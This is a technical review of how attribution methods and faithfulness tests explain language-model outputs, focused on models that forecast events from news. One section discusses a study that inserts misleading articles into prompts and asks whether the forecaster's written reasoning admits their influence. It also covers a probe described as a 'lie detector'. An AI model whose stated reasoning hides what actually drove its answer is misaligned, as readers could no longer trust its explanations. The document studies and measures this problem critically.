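On the fine-tuned model, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which are designed to be complete, did no better than random scores, though integrated gradients used only five steps per integral, too few for a fair test. The simplest methods did best. All the differences were smaller on the instruction-tuned model, where no method consistently beat random scores on a dataset of news articles.

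The rankings of attribution methods also depended on how the text was altered. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave similar rankings, while deletion, replacement symbols and blocked attention gave rankings that agreed little with one another. For the fine-tuned model, all of these procedures gave largely similar rankings. The agreement among the editors is encouraging, but all three had the same kind of training and could share the same faults.

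For forecasts, editing also has a drawback that deletion does not, because it replaces the old evidence with new evidence. If an editor changes "inflation rose to 3.4%" to "inflation fell to 1.9%", the forecast will move by more than the original sentence contributed. The test can show where a forecast is sensitive to the text, but it cannot check the size of a contribution.

### Damaging every word a little

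Soft perturbation, which Zhao and Aletras proposed for classifiers in 2023, removes part of each token's vector instead of keeping or deleting whole words. Each token needs a score between 0 and 1. In the sufficiency test, the score is the probability of keeping each coordinate of the vector, and in the comprehensiveness test it is the probability of setting each coordinate to zero. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps about 80% of its vector in the sufficiency test and loses about 80% in the comprehensiveness test.

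Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, adapted this to models that write text. They measure change with the Hellinger distance between the probabilities p and p′ that the model assigns to all possible next tokens before and after the damage:

H = √[ ½ Σ (√p − √p′)² ]

The distance is 0 for identical forecasts and at most 1. When a forecast with two outcomes moves from 0.70 to 0.45, it is 0.18. The two tests are then

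soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H_kept) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H_removed / H₀

H₀ is the distance after setting every vector to zero, H_kept is the distance after keeping text in proportion to the scores, and H_removed is the distance after removing it in that proportion. Higher values are better for both measures. If H₀ is 0.60, H_kept is 0.15 and H_removed is 0.30, the results are 0.75 and 0.50.

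Zhao and Shan used these tests to compare their own method, ReAGent, with seven established ones. ReAGent replaces random groups of tokens with another model's suggestions and measures how the output changes. It had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons across six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

Two years later, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) described a flaw in the tests. A method whose scores are larger on average keeps more of the text in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test, so it can do better on both without identifying the right words. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, kept 62, and six other methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores ranked second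 of the eight on soft sufficiency, at 0.132, behind Grad-ELLM at 0.138.

The correction is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a fixed share π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. For instance, a method that gives four tokens the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 keeps 2.4 of them on average. Cubing the scores gives 0.51, 0.22, 0.13 and 0.13, which keeps about one token, or a share of 0.25. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

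With this correction, random scores fell to last of nine on sufficiency for the film reviews, on both the Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. ReAGent also lost its lead, ranking eighth of nine on sufficiency for both models when averaged over five datasets, ahead only of random scores. The correction may not fully explain ReAGent's drop, because Huang and Chan also tested different models and ran ReAGent with far fewer steps to save time.

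On comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight other methods on one model and two on the other. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they beat integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method. A test on which random scores do this well cannot support fine distinctions between methods. Grad-ELLM had the best average on all three models, but Huang and Chan used its results on these same tests to choose how many of its layers to combine, which gave it an advantage.

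The correction raises scores to a power, which preserves their order but changes their ratios, so the test no longer checks the scores that a study would publish. It also does not fully answer the objection about unnatural text. The formula, as written, sets whole token vectors to zero at random, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the resulting inputs may still differ from natural ones.

### Why the tests disagree

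On both of the smaller models, Grad-ELLM ranked first of nine on corrected comprehensiveness but seventh on corrected sufficiency. Better measurement would not necessarily remove such conflicts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) presents a small model on which three tests give three different winners, even without noise.

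The model's output is 20 when all four inputs are present. Removing input 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two inputs present, the output is 1 for inputs 1 and 2, 7 for inputs 2 and 3, 6 for inputs 3 and 4, and 5 for inputs 1 and 4. The table compares three sets of scores. Infidelity is computed from single removals, and the other two tests use the two highest-scoring inputs.

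| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any one input. But they rank last on sufficiency, because inputs 1 and 2 are nearly useless without the others. They also rank last on comprehensiveness, because removing inputs 3 and 4 together changes the forecast more than removing inputs 1 and 2.

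This conflict between the tests depends on interactions between inputs. In an additive model, the separate terms would predict the effect of every removal exactly. The inputs with the largest terms would also be the most damaging to lose and the most useful to keep, so one set of scores would do best on all three tests. The tests could still rank two imperfect explanations differently. The example proves that conflicts can occur but doesn't show that they are common.

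Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published tests in a common form, specifying which altered inputs each one uses, what counts as a good response and how it combines the results. Each test checks one of three things: whether scores predict changes in the output, whether the output depends on the highlighted text, or whether the highlighted text is enough to support the output. The researchers conclude that the tests evaluate different claims, rather than measuring one quantity more or less well. A list of important words does not specify which of these claims is meant, so whoever uses the list has to decide.

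Their main case is American lending, where a lender must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither raises them alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The two interacting factors get Shapley values of 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the log odds by 4. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

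An analyst deciding which news report to verify before relying on a forecast is in a similar position and would do better with leave-one-out scores. However, Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend these scores in general, because they are zero for both factors when either alone would trigger the same penalty. Their framework makes the choice explicit, but it does not settle how to treat interactions in the lending case.

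### Preferences for certain words and positions

Some attribution methods favour particular words or positions even when the text carries no information about the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two small classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. One dataset contained only commas and full stops, and another contained only different punctuation marks. As expected, the models performed at chance level. An attribution method without positional bias would therefore give its top score to each of the 20 positions equally often.

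Kamp and colleagues measured the departure from this even spread on a scale from 0 to 1, combining ten training runs for each model. On commas and full stops, the plain gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the first token. LIME scored 0.23 for BERT and 0.07 for ModernBERT. The methods also favoured particular symbols. For ModernBERT on the punctuation marks, this preference was 0.56 for the plain gradient and 0.18 for integrated gradients. ModernBERT usually had weaker position preferences and stronger symbol preferences than BERT.

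Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal this problem. On the punctuation marks, both were within 0.07 of zero for every method, and for the plain gradient they were zero to two decimals. In a sense these scores were correct, since no token made much difference to the output. But a ranking always puts some token first, and a heatmap scaled by its largest score would still show that token brightly. A study should therefore establish that removing the highlighted text has some effect before interpreting which text is highlighted.

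Some of these preferences may come from the model rather than the attribution methods. A model trained on random labels may actually react slightly more to its first token. Kamp and colleagues argue that different methods would then agree on the same trained model, but the methods disagree. This argument is incomplete, because gradient-based and removal-based methods measure different things and can give different results without either being wrong.

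The preferences were much weaker in a second experiment, where the models had the real task of detecting statements about causes and did so almost perfectly. The researchers joined three sentences in all six possible orders. For BERT, the top-scoring word was in the last sentence somewhat more often than it should have been.

These were small classifiers, not forecasters that write text, but the same check is easy to apply to a prompt with several articles. An analyst can shuffle the articles and see whether the high scores follow an article or stay with a position. If they stay with a position, removing whichever article is there will show whether the model itself gives that position more weight.

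### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a definition that combines these concerns. The definition requires a stated family of interventions, such as masking single tokens, and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance.
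- Validity: the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which trained a model to meet this definition. The model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so a masked word is a normal input for it. Under the validity condition, setting tokens to zero in an ordinary language model is not an acceptable test, even if the scores predict the result well.

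The definition addresses the objection about unnatural text more directly than editing or soft perturbation does, but which attribution is right still depends on the chosen family. In the earlier example of four articles, A and B repeat the same statement, while C and D matter only together. The table compares the actual falls in log odds with those predicted by two sets of scores.

| Articles removed | Actual fall | Leave-one-out prediction | Shapley prediction |
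|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C and D | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Leave-one-out scores agree exactly if the family consists of single removals, but not if it consists of removing one pair or the other. The reverse is true of Shapley values. Each set of scores is therefore faithful under one family and unfaithful under the other, even though all these removals are valid for a forecaster trained on prompts with varying numbers of articles. Because of the interactions, no single set of scores fits all four rows.

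An attribution's agreement with a masking test can also be trivial. Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the change in output when they mask that token. Such scores match the effects of single masks by construction, so only masking several tokens at once can test them. In the same paper, they require that users of a model that is interpretable by design can compute the predicted effect without running the model on the altered input, which rules out this circular check.

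Validity is also limited because a model trained to fill in masked words may guess a hidden inflation figure from the surrounding sentences. Its output then shows what it would forecast without seeing the figure, but not what it would forecast if nobody had published the article.

The definition is still better than an unqualified claim of faithfulness, because others can check a claim that states its family and tolerance. The family should match the use. An analyst worried about one false report would test removing single articles, while one worried about an unreliable newspaper would test removing all of its articles at once.

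### What forecasts need in addition

Most of these tests were developed for classifiers that always return the same output for the same text. A forecaster that writes out its reasoning can give 0.70 on one run and 0.62 on the next for the same text, so a test must also measure how much forecasts can differ by chance.

Suppose a model's stated probability has a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs of the same prompt. An analyst runs the full prompt once, then once without each of ten articles, and picks the article whose removal lowers the forecast most. Even if no article has any effect, the measured drop for that article will average about 0.12, because the analyst has picked the largest of ten random differences. Averaging ten runs of each prompt reduces this to about 0.04, but takes 110 runs instead of 11.

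The analyst can find this noise floor for a particular forecaster by running the unchanged prompt as many times as the test requires, treating some of the runs as if an article had been removed, and applying the same calculation. Repeating this many times shows how large a fall chance alone can produce, for example the limit it stays within 95% of the time. The analyst should then use fresh runs to measure the chosen article's effect, because the runs used to choose it tend to exaggerate that effect.

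Deleting an article removes its content, but it also shortens the prompt, moves the remaining articles and gives them more attention. Repeated sampling cannot separate the effect of the content from these other effects. A neutral-text control replaces the article with one of the same length on an unrelated subject. If deleting article 1 lowers the forecast from 0.70 to 0.45, but replacing it with an article about gardening lowers it only to 0.52, the change of content accounts for 0.18 of the drop, and the other 0.07 is the difference between deleting the article and replacing it. The control is useful even for forecasters without sampling noise. Sridhar and colleagues used a similar control to show that much of the apparent benefit of text came from a column of numbers.

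No replacement text is certain to be neutral. An article about gardening may suggest to a forecaster that a search for relevant news found nothing, which is itself evidence. Using several replacements and reporting the spread of the resulting forecasts is therefore better than relying on one. If five replacements gave forecasts between 0.46 and 0.58, the estimated effect of article 1 would range from 0.12 to 0.24, and an attribution score of 0.30 would exceed every estimate.

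## What have these tests found in models that forecast from text?

Some models write out their reasoning when they forecast, and much of the evidence so far concerns whether readers can trust that reasoning as an explanation. In the most detailed study, Sarfati and colleagues removed articles from prompts, inserted misleading ones, read the model's internal state and made a larger model answer without reasoning. The effects of removing articles are leave-one-out scores, so the study uses attribution to check the written reasoning but does not check the attribution itself.

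### Removing one article at a time

The main model was Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. The questions came from OpenForesight, the dataset of Chandak and colleagues. For each of 354 questions with at least one retrieved article, the researchers removed the articles one at a time, renumbered the rest and ran the model again. This gave 1,303 pairs of prompts, one prompt with the article and one without. The model answered each prompt three times, and the researchers measured the change in the forecast as the absolute difference between the average stated probabilities.

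The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing its wording, using the average of a score for shared words and a score for shared sequences of characters. Because runs of the same prompt produce different texts, they measured how similar the three original texts were to one another, then subtracted the similarity between those texts and the ones written without the article. A positive result means that removing the article changed the wording by more than the usual variation between runs.

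The rank correlation between the change in the forecast and the change in the reasoning was only 0.215. In 460 pairs the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these (23%) the reasoning showed no change. If these results are taken at face value, a reader could not have detected the article's effect in those 107 pairs by comparing the two rationales.

However, this measure compares wording, which only roughly reflects content. If the model first wrote "inflation is rising" and then "inflation is falling", the two texts would score as almost identical. Renumbering causes the opposite error. When an earlier article is removed, a rationale that cited "Article 4" will cite "Article 3", so the wording changes even if the argument is the same.

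The forecast measure is also weak because the three runs may give different answers, in which case the average of their stated probabilities mixes confidence in different outcomes. The runs probably disagree often. The removal test used a sampling temperature, which controls randomness, of 1.0. In a separate experiment with ten runs per question, the average share of runs that gave a question's most frequent answer fell from 66% at a temperature of 0.2 to 30% at 2.0.

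### How much of the change is chance?

A threshold of 0.05 is low for an average of three runs. If the stated probability has a standard deviation of σ across runs of the same prompt, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/3). If this noise is roughly normal and the same for every question, we can calculate how often the difference would exceed 0.05 when no article has any effect.

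| Standard deviation between runs | Pairs above 0.05 by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 22% |
| 0.066 | 35% |
| 0.08 | 44% |

The observed share was 35% (460 of 1,303), so a standard deviation of 0.066 would be enough to account for all the apparently influential articles.

A smaller amount of noise could account for the 107 cases of hidden influence. Suppose that 246 articles really influenced the forecast and that the reasoning changed every time, while the other 1,057 had no effect on either. If the noise had a standard deviation just under 0.05, about 214 of the 1,057 would pass the threshold by chance. The wording measure would fall below zero for about half of those, because it centres on zero when nothing has changed. The test would then show 460 influential articles and 107 cases of unchanged reasoning, matching the observed counts, even though no influence was hidden.

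The finding may still be right, but it depends on a number that Sarfati and colleagues do not report. They corrected the reasoning measure for variation between runs, but not the stated probability. The pairs are also not independent, because all the removals for one question share the same three original runs. If those runs are unusually confident, every article for that question can look influential. Noise also weakens correlations, so the true relationship between forecast and reasoning may be stronger than the correlation of 0.215.

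Results from other pipelines suggest how large the noise might be. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) ran a news-reading forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B twice on 500 questions, changing only the random seed. The two forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and for 12% of the questions they fell on opposite sides of 0.5. Each forecast was the median of five sampled answers, so single answers presumably vary more. The 0.06 figure does not transfer directly to Eternis-Forecaster, which is a different model answering a different kind of question, and noise that large would have pushed more than 35% of the pairs over the threshold. But it does make a standard deviation of 0.05 quite plausible.

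Repeated forecasts varied little in *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), but noise that hardly matters when comparing thousands of forecasts can matter a great deal when measuring the effect of one article. A model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance lay between responses and only about 4% between repeated calls. The standard deviation between calls was therefore about 20% of the total standard deviation. If stated probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions, the same split would imply a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs, enough to put 22% of ineffective removals over the threshold.

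Setting the temperature to zero does not completely stop forecasts from varying between runs. In *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026), a language model's forecasts of number series at that setting had a mean absolute error of 0.818, with a standard deviation of 0.009. At a temperature of 1, the error averaged 0.779 with a standard deviation of 0.049, and taking the median of five runs substantially reduced the variation. These figures are average errors over 95 combinations of dataset and setting, so individual forecasts probably vary more.

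The wording of the prompt can matter more than the seed. In *Temporal Leakage in Financial News NLP* (2026), a Qwen model made predictions from news about mergers and acquisitions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.115 with a prompt written for such news and a single seed. With a general prompt and five seeds, it scored −0.022, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds. The difference of about 0.14 is far larger than the seeds alone would explain. An attribution computed under one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the same model under another.

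Even neutral text can change a forecast. When Lu and Zhang added five balanced articles on each question's subject, the average probability of "yes" rose by 0.036 and 0.070 in two versions of the Qwen forecaster, and by 0.029 in one built on a Llama model. Ordinary retrieval had a larger effect, raising the first Qwen version's average from 0.33 without news to 0.49 with it, although only 15% of the questions resolved as "yes". An article's leave-one-out score may therefore include a small effect that almost any article on the subject would have had.

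Three more runs of each original prompt would be enough to measure the missing noise floor. That would add 1,062 runs to the experiment's roughly 6,000.

### Inserting a misleading article

Sarfati and colleagues also tested the reverse change by inserting one misleading article into the prompt for each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet wrote the articles, then judged whether the forecaster's reasoning cited the inserted article and whether it accepted, weighed or rejected it.

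| Response to the inserted article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Influenced, and reasoning mentions it | 81.2% |
| Influenced, but reasoning never mentions it | 2.5% |
| Not influenced, and reasoning mentions it | 14.7% |
| Not influenced, and reasoning never mentions it | 1.6% |

The model was easy to mislead, but its reasoning failed to mention the article in only 2.9% of the questions where the article had an influence. This figure is slightly low because a mention in any one of a question's three runs was enough to count. Counting runs separately gives 3.8%.

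The 2.9% is not directly comparable with the 23% from the removal test, so the two figures don't show that the model discloses false evidence more often than real evidence. Sarfati and colleagues caution that the percentages have different denominators. The insertion test also records whether a judge found a citation, while the removal test records whether the wording changed. A rationale can cite an article without showing how much it affected the forecast, so a model that mentioned every article in its prompt would get a perfect score on the insertion test.

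The inserted articles also differ from retrieved ones. Claude wrote each inserted article to push the forecast in a particular direction, which makes it an obvious thing for the model to discuss, while a retrieved article may only repeat background already in the question. The insertion test is therefore good evidence that the model usually mentions a strong and relevant source, but weaker evidence about the ordinary articles that make up most prompts.

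Inserting an article could also test attribution methods, because the researcher knows which article was added and can measure how far it moved the forecast. If the article moved the forecast a lot, a method that failed to rank it near the top would clearly be faulty.

### Reading the model's internal state

The researchers then used a probe to look for signs of influence inside the model. The probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to estimate the probability that the model's final answer is right. If removing an article changes both this estimate and the stated probability, the activations may reveal an influence that the written reasoning leaves out.

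Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, the rank correlation between the change in the probe's estimate and the change in the stated probability was 0.565. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In the 107 removals where the reasoning had not changed, the probe's estimate moved by 0.065 on average, and it moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of them. In comparable cases where the reasoning had changed, the estimate moved by 0.088 on average.

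Sarfati and colleagues present the probe as a lie detector and contrast its correlation of 0.565 with 0.215 for the written reasoning. That comparison favours the probe, because its figure includes 489 insertions, while the figure for the written reasoning comes from removals only. If insertions tend to produce large changes in both the probe and the forecast, pooling them with the removals would raise the correlation. A fair comparison would use only the 1,303 removals for both.

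Chance variation could also produce some of the agreement. The researchers trained their probes on activations from the written reasoning as well as the prompt. If one run happens to reach a more confident answer, its stated probability and its probe estimate may both rise, even though the missing article had no effect. A direction match of 78.5% is well above the 50% expected if the two measures were unrelated, but they come from the same runs. Comparing two sets of runs of the unchanged prompt would show how much the measures agree when no article is removed.

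The probe gives one number for the whole forecast, so even a perfect result would not make it an attribution method. An analyst would still have to remove each article to find its effect. The probe may, however, give a less noisy number to measure. One way to get that number is to read the probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. Given one right and one wrong answer, probes read there and the stated probability each ranked the right one higher about 76% of the time.

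### Answers given without reasoning

If the model has largely settled on its forecast before it reasons, an analyst could explain the forecast without generating any reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They ended the prompt with an empty reasoning section and the opening of an answer, which forced the model to answer at once. They then compared these runs with ordinary ones, using ten of each kind per question.

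| Question set | Forced answer matches the usual reasoned answer | Rank correlation of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test questions | 67% | 0.90 |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 64% | 0.87 |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 56% | 0.78 |

Agreement was lowest for the early 2026 questions, whose prompts contain no retrieved articles. On the test questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. It mostly made the model more certain, increasing the probability of the leading answer in 67% of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

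Reasoned answers don't always match each other, so a 67% match between forced and reasoned answers could still mean that reasoning changes little. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a reasoned run gave the most common answer at most 66% of the time at any temperature tested. If the 32-billion-parameter model is similar, a forced answer predicts the model's usual answer about as well as another reasoned run would. The figures for the two models are not strictly comparable, but the researchers could check this directly from their ten reasoned runs per question.

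Forced answers are much more practical for attribution than full reasoning, because one pass through the network gives their probabilities without sampling noise. An analyst can therefore apply leave-one-out, Shapley values or gradients to them directly. These probabilities also closely matched the distribution of sampled forced answers, with a correlation of 0.98. Forced answering uses 50 to 70 times less compute than full reasoning, and it avoids the problem that a figure from an article may remain in the reasoning after the article is removed.

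The drawback is that the scores would explain the forced answer, which differs from the answer the user sees for a third of the test questions. Even when the two answers match, they may depend on different articles. For example, the model might rely on the question's resemblance to past events when it answers at once, but on article 3 when it reasons first. The experiment compared answers and confidence, but not how sensitive they were to the evidence. An analyst could settle this by removing articles under both procedures for a sample of questions and checking whether the same ones matter.

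### Attributed and self-reported topics

Chen and colleagues compared the attribution scores from their brain scan of Gemma-2-9B-IT with the model's own account. They gave the model each Wall Street Journal article again with a numbered list of the 46 topics, and asked it to select those relevant to the forecast and assign them weights summing to 100. They averaged the weights across articles within each month, then across months. For each of the fourteen economic quantities, they correlated the topics' average weights with the average size of their attribution scores.

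The correlation was statistically significant for ten quantities but not for the other four: state and local government consumption, residential investment, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the AAA bond rate. With 46 topics, however, even a correlation of 0.29 is significant at the 5% level, and at that value one set of scores accounts for only about 8% of the variance in the other.

The comparison shows that the attribution scores and the model's self-reports differ. It does not establish the researchers' stronger conclusion, that the model's explanations are unreliable guides to its reasoning, because the two accounts come from different tasks. The attribution scores explain the log odds when the model is prompted for a single letter. The self-reports come from a prompt for a list of weighted topics followed by a prediction. The second prompt includes all 46 topic names and makes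 the model choose among them before it predicts. This could change both the forecast and the reasons for it, so each account could be accurate for its own prompt.

The two measures would differ even if the model reported its reasons perfectly. If inflation news raises the log odds in some of a month's articles and lowers them in others, the effects cancel in inflation's monthly attribution score. Inflation's self-reported weight stays high, because the model correctly names it every time and the weights are never negative. The weights also sum to 100 for every article, so an article that barely affects the forecast counts as much as one that determines it.

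There is therefore no more reason to treat attribution scores as the standard here than self-reports. Interventions could help decide between them. For example, researchers could delete the sentences about a topic from each article, rerun the single-letter forecast, and check whether the attribution scores or the self-reported weights better predict the change. Computing attributions for the prediction in the second prompt would also help, because both accounts would then at least explain the same output.

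### Forecasters that combine text with numbers

When a system combines text with a series of numbers, it may not use the content of the text. In the audit by Sridhar and colleagues, replacing the text given to Aurora, MM-TSFlib or TaTS changed the average error by at most 0.16%. One replacement was a sentence listing the future values that the system had to forecast, and even this changed the error by at most 0.14%. The text encoders split numbers into fragments that do not preserve their size, which weakens this last result as evidence that the systems do not use the text. Sridhar and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "a sharp rise is expected" would be a more direct test.

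An average error can hide changes in a single domain. Aurora's mean squared error was 0.033 on economic series but 8.55 on average over nine domains, so doubling the economic error would raise the average by only 0.04%. However, the results for each domain also show little response to the text, apart from isolated changes that the researchers put down to noise.

Error is also the wrong quantity for judging an attribution, because an attribution explains the forecast itself. If the true value is 10 and the forecast is 12 with the text and 8 without it, the text changes the forecast by 4, but the error is 2 either way. For Aurora, the mean squared difference between forecasts with and without text was 0.041, or 0.5% of the mean squared error. Squaring makes small differences look smaller, though. The square roots are 0.20 and 2.9, so the typical change could be up to 7% of the typical error.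 Most of this change may still be noise, since Aurora's forecasts involve random sampling and the same calculation gave a mean squared difference of 0.035 in the runs without a text input.

The researchers retrained the other two systems, MM-TSFlib and TaTS, on each altered text before testing them, so the results show that training on real text gave no benefit over training on scrambled text. A system trained on real text might still have reacted if someone had scrambled its text afterwards. Only the Aurora experiment, which kept the model's weights fixed, directly tests what an existing model does with its text.

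Michaelsson and Nguyen (2026) report a more positive result in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting*. They forecast hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. One trained layer turns four days of rental counts into vectors that a language model can process, and another turns the model's output into a forecast for the next two days. The language model stays fixed. They trained the layers with four kinds of prompt and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and measured the mean squared error on 3,481 test periods.

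| Text in the prompt | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3720 | 0.4333 |
| The same description every time | 0.3728 | 0.4162 |
| Description plus dates, weekdays and hours | 0.3661 | 0.3562 |
| The same, with calendar details from another period | 0.3785 | 0.4235 |

With the larger model, the correct calendar details reduced the error by 18% compared with no text. Replacing them with details from the wrong period removed nearly all of that benefit, so the gain depended on the text's content, not just its presence. The fixed description made no significant difference with either model. With the smaller model, the difference between correct and shuffled details was not significant either (p = 0.065).

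The results probably differ from the earlier audit's largely because of the texts. In the audit's benchmark, the encoders represented consecutive texts almost identically, with average similarities of 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. The calendar details differ for every period and add information that is not in the rental counts, such as an approaching holiday.

The thesis uses only one dataset for this comparison and trains each version once, so its significance tests do not cover variation between training runs. As in the audit, the shuffled version is a separately trained system. The useful text is also close to a set of numbers, so a forecaster that received the weekday and hour as ordinary numerical inputs might have gained as much, but the study does not include one.

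The best version had a lower error than PatchTST, a much smaller network that uses only the rental counts, but the difference was not significant overall. On the 450 periods that included a holiday or other notable date, its error was 18.4% lower. The change in error ranged from a 59% reduction around the anniversary of the 9/11 attacks to a 21% increase around Columbus Day. Each date occurs only once in the test data, so the weather that week may explain these figures as much as the text does.

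### What scores mean when scrambled text changes nothing

If replacing the text with unrelated text leaves the forecast unchanged, the text's meaning had no overall effect for an attribution to explain. Complete scores measured against the unrelated text must then sum to about zero. In a single forecast, two real effects could cancel, such as +6 for a heatwave and −6 for a factory closure. But effects are unlikely to cancel exactly every time, so if the forecast stays the same for hundreds of different texts, any large word scores probably come from the attribution method or from noise.

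Scores measured against an empty prompt can also be misleading. Suppose a system forecasts electricity demand of 100 without text and 104 with any text. A complete method will divide the 4 units among the words of a weather report, and "heatwave" might get most of them, but a text about gardening would raise the forecast by the same 4 units. The total correctly measures the effect of having some text, but the individual word scores are meaningless.

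Gradients do not show when a system hardly responds to the words it is given. In Aurora, the error was about as sensitive to the vectors that carry the text when the text was real (0.15) as when it was the same phrase every time (0.16). Gradient times input could therefore give non-zero scores to words that hardly affect the system, and converting those scores to percentages would make them look as substantial as any others.

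This objection applies less to models that forecast events from news in a prompt. The inserted articles influenced the forecast in 84% of questions. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when a retrieved article mentioned the correct answer, and 26% to 33% of the time when none did. Part of that gap may exist because questions are easier when the answer is already in the news. The insertion test avoids this problem because it changed the text while keeping the question fixed.

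Scrambling the text requires few enough forecasts that an analyst can do it before any attribution. Ten replacement texts require ten more forecasts, or ten sets of runs if the model samples its answers, whereas scoring each word of a long article by removal requires hundreds. If the resulting changes are about as large as the variation between runs of the original prompt, the analyst can skip the word scores. This check has to cover the particular forecasts under study, because the text may affect a model's forecasts around Christmas but not on an ordinary Tuesday.

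## Can a transformer's output be written as a sum over its inputs?

A single list of scores can predict the effect of every removal only if the forecaster is additive. Leemann and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a transformer cannot be additive except in trivial cases, so no attribution method can produce such a list for it. Many real forecasters violate those assumptions, and some language models behave almost additively on the inputs they usually receive.

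### The proof

The proof covers additive models that weight a word differently at each position, so "perfect" could add 1.5 to the log odds as the first word and 1.2 as the second. If a word has a non-zero weight in third position, going from two copies of the word to three must change the log odds by that weight.

A transformer with one layer cannot produce this difference. Attention averages vectors called value vectors, which it derives from the tokens. Every copy of the word enters the network as the same vector, so every copy has the same value vector v. With k copies, each gets a weight of 1/k, and the average is

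k × (1/k) × v = v

for every k. The rest of the network receives only this average and the vector of the token at which the model gives its answer, which is also the same for every k. The output therefore cannot depend on the number of copies, as an additive model requires.

Any weights that sum to one, equal or not, will average identical vectors to v. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) notes that this constraint also prevents the network from lowering all its attention weights at once, even when no token is relevant.

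Adding attention heads does not help, because each head still returns the same average for every k. Adding layers does not help either, because the first layer passes identical vectors to the second for every k, and the same argument applies there. The argument also holds for models that write text, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The third copy averages three identical vectors and the tenth averages ten, so both produce the same result. The only additive models still possible are constants and functions of the first token alone.

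### Word order and start tokens

The proof leaves out position. The older transformers BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, so two copies of a word enter as different vectors. Many newer models instead use rotary encodings, which *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) describes as rotations of the queries and keys, the vectors used to compute attention weights. Rotary encodings change the weights but not the value vectors, so the proof still holds for these models.

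A larger gap is that the proof by Leemann and colleagues leaves out the text around the repeated word. BERT's input always begins with a special start token, and a prompted forecaster receives instructions and a question along with the articles. Leemann and colleagues treat the start token as an ordinary token, so the sequences in their proof contain only copies of one word.

Suppose a start token with value vector v₀ comes before n copies of the word, and attention is uniform. The start token's share is 1/(n + 1), which is a half with one copy, a third with two and an eleventh with ten. The average is now

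v + (v₀ − v) / (n + 1)

which depends on n, so later layers could in principle recover the count. A fixed template of m tokens has a similar effect, with a share of m/(n + m).

A transformer with a start token and uniform attention can be almost additive. Suppose the start token's value vector is (1, 0) and each word's is (0, w), where w is the word's weight. If the words are "good", "bad" and "perfect", with weights of 0.6, −1 and 1.5, uniform attention over the four tokens gives the average (0.25, 0.275). Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.1, the sum of the three weights. The layers after attention would have to learn this division, which a large enough network can approximate closely if the length of the text is limited.

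Other work supports the idea that transformers can count. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer of a decoder-only transformer can compute each token's position without position encodings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) finds that trained models do this, and conjectures that they do it by counting the earlier tokens.

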